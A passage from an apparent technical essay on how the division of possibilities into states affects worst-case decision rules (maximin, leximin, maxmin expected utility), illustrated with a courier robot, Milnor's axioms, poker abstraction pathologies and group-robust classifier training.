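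Part of the trouble is that the courier compares a new description with old records. Photo search has the same problem. A program turns each stored photo into a list of numbers and looks for the lists closest to the query's. *FastFill* (2023) explains that results are poor if a new program processes the query but the stored lists come from the old one. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) points out that the new lists may not even have the same length. The simplest remedy, called backfilling, is to run the new program on all the stored photos. The courier can do the same and look for kind 417 among its 100 trips only if it kept camera images of them, not just the three words.

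Even with backfilling, an ordinary morning has about a 90% chance of matching none of the 100 trips if the 1,000 kinds are equally common. But most mornings in the log would have looked just as unprecedented, so the courier can score each of the 101 mornings by how much it differs from the other 100, and raise an alarm only if today's score is higher than at least 96 of the others. At most five mornings can score that high. If one unchanged process produced all the mornings and their order makes no difference, today is no more likely than any other day to be one of the five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 101, however finely the model divides the roads.

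This works only if the choice of model and score doesn't single out today, as a heading like "mornings since the upgrade" would. It limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the courier would catch a real change.

Alarm can also be justified when the world hasn't changed. A family that learns its water pipes are made of lead has good reason to change its routine, even though the house is the same as before. Years without visible harm are evidence against dangers that would have been noticed by now, but lead poisoning can go unnoticed for a long time.

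### Splintering as a signal for caution

Armstrong complains that designs such as quantilizers let you set how cautious the agent is but don't offer a good guide to when it should be cautious. He proposes that an agent should become conservative when its goal splinters, and more so the more it splinters. This is more selective than looking for precedents. If the courier's goal is to earn a fixed fee per parcel, 1,000 kinds of road don't make the goal ambiguous, so the courier can set out as usual. But the police program should stop and ask, because whether a transplant patient counts as dead depends on whether death means "heart stopped" or "brain dead".

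The proposal is hard to apply when the goal is to stay close to past experience, because it is unclear whether a road of kind 417 has a counterpart in the old model. If every dry surface counts as the old state "dry", the morning keeps its old value and the alarm does not go off. But if the courier follows Armstrong's advice and compares the new model with its training environment, only the surfaces it met there have counterparts. "Stay with familiar weather" and "stay with familiar surfaces" then fit the log equally well but lead to different conclusions about today. The alarm goes off because the goal has splintered, even though the world has not changed.

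Becoming conservative doesn't help this agent, because it means staying closer to past experience, and what counts as close is now in doubt. Staying at the depot may be as unprecedented as driving. The courier could always treat new states as being as familiar as the old ones they replace, but then a courier that had only "wet" would treat ice as familiar even after learning to recognise it. Someone therefore has to decide which new states count as old before splintering can distinguish the harmless upgrade from real novelty.

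In a new world, the alarm can also fail to go off, because a classifier that has learned only the colour rule has no second rule that would classify the white cat differently. Ordinary novelty detectors may not flag the cat either. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detection became much worse as the link between an irrelevant feature and the label grew stronger in training, and in Holtman's example the link between colour and label is perfect. Armstrong considers getting the right extension among the candidates a bigger challenge than choosing between them.

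Filan raises the opposite worry, that the alarm might never stop. Almost every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than it has ever been. For any goal, one can write a version that reverses when the blockchain reaches a new length. Armstrong agrees that "model splintering is constantly happening", but says that few of the possible extensions are worth considering. Filan asks how to program this, and Armstrong suggests penalising complexity and unexplained reversals, and using what people say about how their preferences should behave. He also suggests averaging over the candidates. Filan objects that averaging a goal with its opposite gives indifference. Armstrong answers that a sudden reversal has no more support than a sudden doubling, so these possibilities should cancel out. He compares the problem to induction, and Filan concludes that solving it requires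 a prior over concepts.

Armstrong mainly filters changes by their relevance to human values. An agent can ignore a longer blockchain, but not a change that would switch off everyone's consciousness. To apply this filter, the agent needs to know what people care about, so once again its rule for when to be cautious depends on particular things in the world.

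## What maximin ignores about the division into states, and what it does not

A courier that can't tell whether a road of kind 417 has a precedent could turn to the other goal, maximin, and take the road whose worst payoff is highest. Maximin doesn't need a log, a density or a measure of distance. In the three-state model, the hill road pays 0 at worst and the valley road pays 4, so the courier takes the valley road. Dividing the weather into 1,000 road surfaces doesn't change this choice if the payoffs still depend only on whether the morning is dry, rainy or icy. Each road's list of payoffs gets longer, but its lowest payoff stays the same.

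### Copies of a state

A decision under ignorance is a choice made without probabilities for the states. Laplace's rule for such decisions is to give every state the same probability and choose the act with the highest average payoff. With three states, the hill road averages 6 and the valley road 5, so the courier takes the hill road. But if its model splits ice into two states, ice on odd dates and ice on even dates, with the same payoffs, the averages become 4.5 and 5, and the courier takes the valley road. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls this sensitivity to how states are divided the most influential objection to Laplace's rule, because the division seems arbitrary.

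The mathematician John Milnor turned the objection into an axiom. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules for these decisions by the axioms they satisfy, and the version published in 1954 includes one called column duplication. In a table with a row for each act and a column for each state, adding an exact copy of a column must not change the ranking of the acts. Maximin satisfies this axiom because copying a number doesn't change which number is lowest. Laplace's rule violates it, as the example of odd and even dates shows.

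Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's results on which axioms single out which rule. Maximin and Laplace's rule both rank acts consistently, don't depend on how states are named, and rank one act above another if its payoff is higher in every state. Adding the axiom that the ranking must not change when every act's payoff in one state rises by the same amount gives Laplace's rule. Maximin breaks that axiom. Suppose the depot pays a bonus of 5 on icy mornings, whichever road the courier takes. The hill road's lowest payoff rises to 5, while the valley road's stays at 4 because it comes from rain, so maximin now ranks the hill road higher.

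### Why the middle payoffs drop out

Column duplication restricts a rule much more than it seems to. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved this in a paper first published in 1972. In its reprint, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, emphasise that their approach doesn't presuppose a fixed list of states, unlike the standard theories of subjective probability. As Maskin states the theorem, it has five conditions:

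- an act that is best in a large set of acts is also best in any smaller set that contains it;
- if two acts are both best in a small set, a larger set can't leave one of them best without the other;
- if an act is best, so is any available act that pays at least as much in every state;
- the names of the states make no difference;
- deleting copies of a state makes no difference.

A rule meets all five conditions if and only if it ranks acts solely by their best and worst payoffs, and never ranks an act lower for having a higher best or worst payoff. Maximin and Hurwicz's criterion are two such rules. Hurwicz's criterion ranks acts by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs. The hill road's payoffs run from 0 to 10 and the valley road's from 4 to 6, so Hurwicz's criterion ranks the hill road higher if the best payoff gets more than half the weight.

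*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose there are three states, act A yields (0, 0, 10) and act B yields (10, 10, 0). Each act yields the same payoff in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in the names of the states, so A and B tie. B also ties with act C, which yields (0, 10, 10), because B and C differ only in the names of the states. Therefore A ties with C. Any act that yields (0, x, 10), with x between 0 and 10, is at least as good as A and no better than C, so it ties with both.

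The courier's hill road could therefore yield 1 in rain instead of 8 without any rule of this kind ranking it lower, although it rained on 36 of the 100 logged trips. This is hard to accept even without a log, because C yields at least as much as A in every state and more in the middle one, yet the two acts tie. Gustafsson uses essentially the same construction to prove an impossibility theorem. If a rule is transitive, treats states symmetrically and doesn't let an added act change the ranking of the others, it can't both ignore copies of states and always prefer an act like C to an act like A.

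He concludes that the objection to Laplace's rule proves too much, since it would also rule out every plausible rival. A defender of maximin can reply that column duplication matters more than the preference for C. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Gustafsson discusses, counts column duplication among the indispensable axioms, because a person who knows nothing about the states has no reason to treat copies of a state as separate, equally probable states. But this defends maximin only for an agent with no information about the states, and the courier has information from 100 trips.

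Milnor gets from Arrow and Hurwicz's family of rules to maximin by requiring that if two acts tie for best, an available act that pays their average in each state must also be best. Acts that pay (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie because they differ only in the names of the states. Their average pays (0, 5, 5), so it ties with them, although its best payoff is half as high. Repeating the step lowers the best payoff to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. Milnor also requires that small changes in payoffs not suddenly reverse the ranking of acts, so in the limit (0, 0, 10) ties with (0, 0, 0), and only the worst payoff counts.

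### When a split reveals different payoffs

Column duplication applies only to exact copies. Rain and ice aren't copies, because the hill road's payoff is 8 in one and 0 in the other. If the courier merges them into "wet", each road has a single payoff in that state, and the courier's choice of road depends on which payoffs the model uses.

| Payoff listed for "wet" | Hill road's lowest payoff | Valley road's lowest payoff | Maximin's choice |
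|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 40 wet trips | 7.2 | 4.1 | Hill |
| Lowest payoff on any wet trip | 0 | 4 | Valley |
| None, because rain and ice stay separate | 0 | 4 | Valley |

The average payoff is (36 × 8 + 4 × 0)/40 = 7.2 for the hill road and (36 × 4 + 4 × 5)/40 = 4.1 for the valley road. Both roads have higher payoffs in dry weather, so these averages are their lowest payoffs in the coarse model, and the courier takes the hill road. When the courier separates ice from rain, the lowest payoffs fall to 0 for the hill road and 4 for the valley road, so it takes the valley road instead.

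An average is never below the lowest number in it, so splitting a cell to which the model assigns its average payoff can lower an act's worst payoff but never raise it. The choice between two acts changes if the leading act's worst payoff falls by more than its lead plus whatever the other act loses. The hill road led by 3.1 and lost 7.2, while the valley road lost only 0.1, so the choice changes to the valley road.

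The coarsest model has a single cell and lists each road's average over the whole log, 8.88 for the hill road and 5.24 for the valley road, so maximin gives the same ranking as expected payoff. In the finest model, maximin ranks the roads by their worst mornings. When an agent averages within cells and then applies maximin, its partition determines where its rule falls between these two.

The averages also bring in the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. If p is the share of wet mornings with ice, the hill road's average payoff in wet weather is 8 − 8p and the valley road's is 4 + p. The courier takes the hill road as long as p is below 4/9, or about 44%. In the log, p is 10%, but under the pre-dawn timetable, which swaps the probabilities of rain and ice, p is 90% and the courier takes the valley road. The choice also depends on which states the model merges. If the courier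 groups rain with dry weather, as the route planner did, the hill road's lowest payoff is 0 and the valley road's is 5, so the courier takes the valley road.

Further refinement can reverse the choice again. Suppose 9 of the 36 rainy trips were in downpours, when the valley road partly floods and its payoff is −2. Its payoff on the other 27 is 6, so its average in rain is still 4. The hill road's payoff is 8 in all kinds of rain. Once downpours and drizzle are separate states, the valley road's worst payoff is −2 and the hill road's is 0, so the courier takes the hill road. From the same log, the courier chose the hill road with two states, the valley road with three and the hill road with four. Developers also average within cells and consider the worst case across them when they train a classifier to do well on its worst group of examples, and some poker programs average over similar hands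 that they have merged.

If the model instead pays every merged cell at its minimum, coarse and fine models always agree, because the order in which we take minima makes no difference:

min over cells C of (min over s in C of u(a, s)) = min over all s of u(a, s).

This solves the problem only for someone who already knows the minimum. To assign the right payoff to "wet", the courier's designers must know about ice, and to assign the right payoff to "rain", they must know about downpours. They could instead enter a cautious estimate that they are sure is no higher than the true minimum. Later refinements can then only raise an act's worst payoff or leave it unchanged, as long as every new entry lies between the old estimate and the true minimum.

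### Seeing the weather before choosing

So far the courier has had to choose a road without seeing the weather. If it can see which state holds before it chooses, refinement helps. It takes the hill road in dry weather for a payoff of 10, the hill road in rain for 8 and the valley road on ice for 5. This guarantees it 5, whereas picking one road for every morning could guarantee at most 4.

The guarantee for an agent that can see only which cell it is in is

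min over cells C of (max over acts a of (min over s in C of u(a, s))).

Suppose we split one of the cells that an agent can see into two. The act that was best for the whole cell is still available in both parts, and its worst payoff in either part is at least as high as before. The agent may also find a better act for one of the parts. The split can therefore raise the guarantee but never lower it.

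A sensor doesn't always raise the guarantee. If the courier can tell only dry from wet, it can take the hill road in dry weather, but on wet mornings it can guarantee no more than 4, so the overall guarantee stays at 4. Based on the log, its average payoff would still rise from 5.24 to 7.64. A courier that judged sensors by maximin alone would see no benefit in this one, because improvements outside the worst case don't change the maximin value.

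It also matters whether the designers or the courier can see the distinction. Separating rain from ice in a table lowered the hill road's worst payoff from 7.2 to 0, correcting an estimate that was too high. Giving the courier an ice sensor raised its guaranteed payoff, because it could then use a new strategy, "hill road unless there is ice".

### Worst cases that no state could produce

Giving a merged cell its minimum reward produces an exact worst-case estimate for a single choice, but over several steps it can make the estimate too pessimistic. Suppose a longer delivery has two legs and the weather stays the same throughout. In rain, the first leg yields 4 and the second yields 1. On ice, the first yields 1 and the second yields 4. The total is 5 in either case. If the model merges rain and ice into "wet" and gives each leg its minimum reward, the total is 1 + 1, or 2.

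The estimate is too low because it treats the weather as an opponent that can choose ice for the first leg and rain for the second. No actual morning does this. If u_t(s) is the payoff of step t in state s, then

min over s of Σ u_t(s) ≥ Σ (min over s of u_t(s)).

On the left, one state must explain the whole sequence, while on the right the opponent can pick a new state at every step and so do at least as much damage. The gap can grow with the number of steps. Over ten legs that alternate in the same way, the true total is 25 and the estimate is 10. Splitting "wet" into rain and ice removes the impossible sequences and raises the estimate to the true total. If the weather could change between legs in the worst possible way, the lower estimate would be correct.

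Computer scientists have the same problem when they check a program by merging its states. The check may find a route to failure that the real program can't follow, because the route combines steps from different states. They call this a spurious counterexample and remove it by splitting the cells involved.

The same error can arise in a single choice if the courier picks its road at random and we count expected payoffs. If it takes the hill road with probability 1/9, its expected payoff is about 4.44 in both rain and ice, more than the 4 guaranteed by always taking the valley road. But a model that merges rain and ice into "wet" and gives each road its lowest payoff lists 0 for the hill road and 4 for the valley road, so any chance of taking the hill road appears to lower the expected payoff. This model uses the ice payoff for the hill road and the rain payoff for the valley road, although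 the weather can't depend on a private random draw.

### New possibilities and the loss of guidance

An expansion adds new possibilities without removing any, so it can only lower an act's worst payoff or leave it unchanged. If the valley road has a payoff of 1,000 in a newly discovered state, its worst payoff stays the same, but a payoff of −50 in that state would lower its worst payoff to −50.

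Suppose the courier learns that it could lose 20 to a landslide on the hill road. It was already taking the valley road, so nothing changes. Then it learns that it could lose 50 to a river flood on the valley road, and it switches to the hill road. Then someone mentions that it could lose 100 if a bridge on the hill road collapses, and it switches back. At each stage, the courier avoids the road with the worst known danger, so it may avoid a road only because someone has studied that road more carefully.

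This can continue indefinitely if losses have no limit, but it ends in a tie if they do. Suppose the worst possible outcome is losing the robot, with a payoff of −1,000. Once the model contains a way to lose the robot on each road, however improbable, both roads have that worst payoff. So does staying at the depot, because the depot could burn down. Maximin then ranks all three options equally, even if the courier can see ice on the hill road, because the ice doesn't rule out the other disasters.

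A cell for "anything else" doesn't avoid this. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that such a cell can turn expansions into refinements, but maximin needs a payoff for the cell from the start. If the designers enter −1,000 for every road, the roads tie before anyone has discovered anything. If they enter something higher, a later discovery can lower the worst payoff, as in an ordinary expansion.

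### Breaking the ties

Lexical maximin, or leximin, compares the next-worst payoffs when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. If the only disaster in the model is a fire that causes a loss of 1,000 on either road, the worst payoffs are equal. Leximin then compares the next-worst, 0 and 4, so the courier takes the valley road as before.

But leximin depends on how many cells contain the bad outcomes. Suppose the model has the three kinds of weather and two disasters. In a landslide, the payoff is −1,000 on the hill road and 5 on the valley road. In a flood, it is 8 on the hill road and −1,000 on the valley road. Each road's list has −1,000 once, so leximin compares the next-worst payoffs, 0 and 4, and the courier takes the valley road. If the model splits floods into river floods and burst dams, with the same payoffs, the valley road's list has −1,000 twice, and the courier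 takes the hill road. If it also splits landslides into two kinds, both lists have −1,000 twice, and the courier takes the valley road again.

Maskin shows that leximin satisfies only a weakened form of column duplication. Leximin is guaranteed to ignore duplicated columns only when no payoff of one act equals any payoff of another. In that case the acts' worst payoffs differ, so leximin gives the same result as maximin. The guarantee doesn't cover ties, which is where the courier needs leximin.

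One could try to repair this by deleting all copies before applying leximin, but whether two states are copies depends on which acts are available. Suppose a new road crosses below the dam site on a high bridge, so that its payoff is −1,000 in river floods and landslides but 3 in every other state, including when the dam bursts. The two kinds of flood are then no longer copies, so the valley road's second −1,000 returns to the list and the courier switches from the valley road to the hill road. Adding the new road changes the courier's choice between the other two, even though it would never take the new road, which is worse than the hill road by leximin. Gustafsson warns of this kind of inconsistency for any rule that is sensitive to copies and distinguishes states by the available acts.

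*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives up column duplication and assigns a weight to every rank, from the worst payoff to the best. If all the weights are positive, an act with a higher payoff in one state and no lower payoff in any other always ranks higher. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the valley road scores 4.7 and the hill road 4.4. But splitting dry weather into two states requires a fourth weight, and with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the valley road scores 4.9 and the hill road 5.4. The criterion treats the number of states as fixed, so it doesn't determine how the weights should change when that number does.

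### Ignoring remote possibilities

The courier could avoid most of these ties by ignoring very improbable disasters. Suppose it drops every state with a probability below 3%. In the three-state model, it keeps ice, which has a probability of 4%, and takes the valley road. If it splits ice into black ice and frozen slush, with 2% each, it drops both. The lowest remaining payoff is then 8 on the hill road and 4 on the valley road, so the courier takes the hill road. If it instead splits rain into 18 kinds with 2% each, it drops all of them, and the valley road seems to guarantee 5, although it pays only 4 on 36% of mornings.

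This fault is easy to correct. The courier can drop each road's worst payoffs up to a total probability of 3%, instead of dropping states one by one, and compare the lowest payoffs that remain. Splitting ice into kinds with equal payoffs doesn't change the total probability that the hill road's payoff is 0, so it no longer affects the choice of road. The courier takes the valley road with a 3% limit, but with a 5% limit it can ignore all the ice, so it takes the hill road.

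The corrected rule is no longer a rule for decisions under ignorance. It needs a limit, which the designers have to choose, and a probability for every disaster, including those that have never occurred, for which the smoothing rules give different probabilities. The corrected rule also leaves out how bad the dropped outcomes are, so an ice patch with a loss of 10 and a collapse with a loss of 1,000 count the same if both fall within the limit.

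### Maximin over a set of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic way to combine caution with probabilities in 1989. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, gives the agent a set P of probability distributions instead of a single one. The value of an act is its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set:

V(a) = min over p in P of Σ p(s) u(a, s).

The agent picks the act with the highest value. If P contains every possible distribution, this rule is ordinary maximin, and if P contains only one, the rule is to maximize expected payoff. The model's conditions on preferences include certainty independence, which means that mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the agent prefers. *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Hart, Modica and Schmeidler, 1990) uses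 this and related conditions to derive the value of a game against an opponent. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly takes its worst case over a set of world models.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives one such set. With s = 2, the set contains every probability distribution obtained by adding two imaginary trips to the courier's log and dividing them among the states. The hill road's expected payoff is lowest when both imaginary trips are icy, at 888/102, or about 8.7. The valley road's is lowest when both are rainy, at 532/102, or about 5.2, so the courier takes the hill road. Splitting a state into copies does not change these values, because the set still allows exactly the same total probabilities for each payoff.

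Not every set of distributions has this property. Suppose the designers admit any distribution that gives each cell a probability of at least 1%. If they split the ice cell into 20 kinds of ice, the minimum probability of ice rises from 1% to 20%. Maxmin expected utility is therefore invariant under duplication only if the new set of distributions permits the same probabilities for the old cells as the original set did.

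The rule also reduces the loss in value when a split reveals unequal payoffs. Suppose the courier knows that 40% of mornings are wet but has lost the record of how many were icy. If it allows for every possible share of ice, the hill road's value falls from 8.88 to 6, because all the wet mornings might be icy. The fall is the wet cell's probability, 0.4, times 7.2, the difference between the cell's old payoff and its minimum. Under ordinary maximin the hill road lost the full 7.2. The valley road's value is now 5.2, so the courier still takes the hill road.

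The rule can also rank acts when they all have the same worst payoff. If a fire would cost 1,000 on either road, Walley's set can assign both imaginary trips to it. The hill road is then worth about −10.9 and the valley road about −14.5, so the courier still has a reason to prefer the hill road. Adding ten more disasters that each cost 1,000 on either road doesn't change these values, because all the disasters share the same two imaginary trips.

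What the agent should do with the set when it discovers a new state is a separate question. *Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies an agent that starts with a single distribution and ordinary expected utility, but may follow maxmin expected utility after discoveries enlarge its state space. One of the paper's conditions, likelihood consistency, preserves the relative probabilities of the old states as the agent becomes aware of more possibilities. Proposals with this feature are known as reverse Bayesianism.

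For the courier, this means that dry, rain and ice stay in the ratio 60 : 36 : 4 after it learns about landslides, while the probability of a landslide can lie anywhere from 0 to some upper limit. Suppose the payoff in a landslide is −1,000 on the hill road and 5 on the valley road. The courier then takes the hill road if the upper limit is below about 0.36% and the valley road if it is above. The Perks rule's estimate for landslides, about 0.25%, is below this cut-off, and the add-one estimate, about 0.96%, is above it. The choice of road therefore depends on the upper limit for landslides, which the old ratios don't determine.

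Growing awareness can also make the set smaller. The courier that had lost its record of ice gave the hill road a value of 6. If it finds camera images of its wet trips and learns to recognise ice in them, it can narrow its estimate of the share of ice to about 10%, and the value rises towards 8.88.

### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called a simplified model like the courier's a small world. A small world merges states of a larger world without leaving any out, so an outcome it treats as final may be a gamble in the larger world. In the coarse model, taking the hill road in wet weather always yields 7.2, but in the three-state model it is a gamble between 8 and 0.

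An agent that maximises expected payoff can use the small world without error if every entry is the correct average. The hill road's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 8.88, the same as in the three-state model. An agent that follows maximin needs each entry to be the minimum instead. The correct entry for "wet" depends on the decision rule, and in both cases someone has to work it out from the larger world.

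Mistakes are more serious for maximin. If the designers forget about ice and enter 8 for the hill road in wet weather, they overstate its expected payoff by only 0.32, because ice has a 4% probability and lowers the payoff by 8. They overstate its worst payoff by the full 8. Overlooking a very rare state has little effect on an expected payoff unless the loss is enormous, but it can change the worst case as much as overlooking a common state.

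Savage also saw that a small world can mislead without any visible inconsistency. Suppose the courier's model counts delivered parcels, but each parcel is worth one coin on dry mornings and three on wet ones. If the courier maximises coins, a parcel matters three times as much to its choices on a wet morning. Only 40% of mornings are wet, but someone who knew only the number of parcels would explain these choices perfectly with a 2/3 probability of wet weather. The choices would satisfy Savage's axioms whether outcomes were measured in parcels or coins, but the two descriptions would give different probabilities.

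Savage didn't think anyone could avoid the problem by always using the largest world. He thought it would be ridiculous to plan even a picnic with every possible state in view, and he could offer no general principle for choosing a small world beyond judgment and experience. Gustafsson considers fixing the division by treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He expects this to produce an enormous number of states, because some conceivable act would have different outcomes in the two parts of almost any state we split.

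Maximin can use a division with fewer cells. The courier needs to separate two states only if one of its available roads has different payoffs in them. When a new road opens, the courier may have to split some cells further, but each old road has the same payoff in every part of a split cell, so the ranking of the old roads stays the same. The shortcut that causes inconsistency in leximin is therefore safe for maximin. The courier must still know every payoff each road can produce, including the payoff in a downpour or a landslide that nobody has recorded.

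## Cases in which the grouping decided the worst case

The courier example is invented, but people who build poker programs, train classifiers or compare social institutions also group possibilities before they look for the worst case. Changing the groups can change which strategy, classifier or policy the worst-case rule selects. It can also change only the score, as when the same classifier gets a lower worst-case score because someone split one of the groups.

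### Poker programs that merge cards and bets

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's strategies correspond to the states. An equilibrium strategy is the maximin choice because it has the highest expected payoff against the most damaging opponent. In 2009, programs could solve games with about 10^12 game states, but even two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bets has about 10^18. Designers therefore merged similar hands or left out some bet sizes, solved the smaller game and used its solution in the full one. They assumed that keeping more detail in the smaller game would give a stronger strategy, and roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest game had won the field's competition each year.

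Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card and the players bet again. If neither player folds, a player whose private card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher private card wins.

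They measured each strategy's exploitability, which is how far its worst-case payoff in the full game falls below the best payoff any strategy can guarantee. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and an equilibrium strategy of the full game scores 0. In the simplified games below, a player learns only whether the shared card matches its own. Some of these games also merge private cards, for the player, for the opponent in the player's model, or for both.

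| Private cards the player tells apart | Private cards the modelled opponent tells apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King from the rest | King from the rest | 272.2 |
| King from the rest | All three | 274.1 |
| All three | All three | 359.9 |
| None | None | 755.8 |

When both players could tell jacks from queens, exploitability rose by about a third, from 272.2 to 359.9. The finer grouping changed the result because it led to a different strategy with a lower true guarantee. The most exploitable strategy in the table came from the game in which players could not tell any private cards apart, so finer groups are not always worse.

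The choice of equilibrium doesn't explain the result. A game can have many equilibria, and a solver may return any of them, so Waugh and colleagues also computed the least exploitable one for each simplified game. In the game that kept all three cards separate for both players, that equilibrium's exploitability was still 357.7.

Bets produced the same effect. In a version without fixed bets, a program that recognises only "all-in", and so treats every bet as a bet of all the remaining chips, had an exploitability of 238.0. Adding a bet the size of the pot raised this to 373.3, so a designer with computing power for only that extra bet would have done better without it. Adding a half-pot bet lowered exploitability to 185.4, and adding a double-pot bet lowered it to 94.0.

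Waugh and colleagues explain the mechanism with a game in which the player chooses A or B and the opponent chooses one of four columns. The entries are the player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the player chooses B with probability p, the expected payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. The highest expected payoff the player can guarantee is about 5.33, at p = 8/9, where columns c and d give the same expected payoff.

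Suppose the player's model contains only columns a and b. Every p from 5/8 upwards seems to guarantee 7. This range includes the true optimum, and even the worst p in it guarantees 3.75 in the full game. If the model also includes column c, the best choice becomes p = 6/11, which seems to guarantee about 6.36 but yields only about 3.27 against column d. The player has moved towards A to defend against c, but A does worst against d, which the model still lacks. Adding c makes the model more accurate, yet the player now chooses a strategy that guarantees less in the full game than any that seemed optimal under the smaller model.

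Giving the player more options can also lower its true guarantee. If the model contains only act B and column c, the player chooses B, whose true guarantee is 5. If the model also contains A, the player chooses A because it pays 8 in column c, where B pays 5, but A's true guarantee is 0.

None of this can happen if the model includes everything the opponent can do. The guarantee in the model is then the true one, and giving the player more strategies can only raise it, as the ice sensor did for the courier. In Leduc Hold'em with an unsimplified opponent, exploitability fell from 219.3 when the player could not tell private cards apart to 69.0 when it recognised kings and 55.2 when it recognised all three cards. A player that saw everything but planned against an opponent who noticed only whether the shared card matched their own was exploitable by 459.5. It did worse than a player that ignored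 its own card until the shared card appeared but planned against an unsimplified opponent. However, representing even one player in full is usually infeasible in large games.

For a single choice, if each payoff in the simplified model differs from every true payoff in its cell by at most ε, the selected act's true worst payoff is at most 2ε below the highest true worst payoff of any act. One ε covers the error in the selected act's entries, and the other covers the error in the best act's entries. When the courier averaged rain and ice, the largest error was 7.2, for the hill road on ice, so the bound was 14.4. The actual shortfall was 4.

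Games with several moves need more complex bounds. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) proves general bounds for simplifications in which players forget some of what they knew. For some games, finding the grouping with the lowest bound at one stage is a clustering problem in which the distance between two cells is how much merging them raises the bound. The groups then depend on how much a player could lose from a merge, whereas earlier programs grouped hands by strength.

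Good groupings can also be very coarse. The algorithms in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (2018) approximated equilibria with as few as 0.9% of the original game's information sets (groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart). This suggests that the choice of which distinctions to keep can matter more than the number kept.

### Classifiers trained for their worst group

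An image classifier with a high average accuracy may still fail on a rare kind of image. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which trains the classifier to minimise its average loss in the worst of several groups:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of E[loss of θ in group g],

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The method averages within cells and takes the worst case across them. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, point out that the distribution inside each group stays fixed, so the method doesn't protect against changes within a group.

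One of Sagawa's tests used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background, so the background was a good but imperfect clue. Another test asked whether a celebrity had blond hair, and blond men were rare. The researchers grouped the images by correct label and misleading clue (background or gender), which gave four groups in each test. The table shows approximate worst-group accuracy on new images.

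| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary regularisation | 60% | 77% |
| Birds, strong regularisation | 21% | 85% |
| Hair, ordinary regularisation | 41% | 41% |
| Hair, strong regularisation | 38% | 87% |

Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training examples. Without enough of it, the network gets nearly every training image right, so no group has a high loss for the method to reduce. With strong regularisation, the grouping made a large difference, and average accuracy stayed above 93% in all eight cases. The grouping changed the verdict here because training with the groups produced a different classifier.

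A coarser grouping, with only waterbirds and landbirds, would have hidden the problem. A classifier that recognised every waterbird on water and 60% of those on land would have scored 98% on waterbirds, because only one in 20 was on land. Training for the worse of the two groups would then have done little to correct the errors on waterbirds on land.

Designers can also use the wrong groups without knowing it. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues examined a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, was 0.87. When they split the same program's results by whether patients had a chest drain, the figure was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the program did worse on untreated patients, for whom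 a missed diagnosis matters most. A hospital that used the lower figure to compare programs might choose differently, but the study didn't test that.

Splitting a group can lower a fixed classifier's worst-group accuracy but never raise it, and the same holds for the courier's averaged payoffs. With one image per group, a single mistake brings worst-group accuracy to 0%, so all imperfect classifiers tie. Small groups also produce bad scores by chance. If a classifier is right 85% of the time in each of 100 groups, and the test has 50 images per group, the worst group will typically score a little above 70%.

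In 2020, Nimit Sohoni and colleagues tried to find hidden groups automatically. They trained a standard classifier, clustered its internal features within each class, and used the clusters as groups for a second round of training. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 63% to 76% on the bird task and from about 40% to 55% on the hair task. With the true groups, the same kind of training reached about 91% and 89%. The clusters therefore recovered some of the relevant distinctions, but far from all.

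Jian and Yang also used clusters when they trained two small language models to rank pairs of responses. They divided the examples into six groups with K-means, a method that assigns each example to the nearest of several centres. They tested each model after ordinary training and after training for the worst group, in five settings that ranged from unchanged data to several simultaneous shifts. Training for the worst group raised worst-group accuracy in six of the ten comparisons and lowered it in four, with changes from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points.

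These gains are far smaller than Sagawa's, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. They may be smaller because the clusters didn't match the distinctions on which the models failed. K-means groups texts by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. Designers don't have to name the groups, but the worst case depends on the distance metric and the number of clusters, so changing either could change a model's worst-group score without retraining.

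### Language models trained against a shift in preferences

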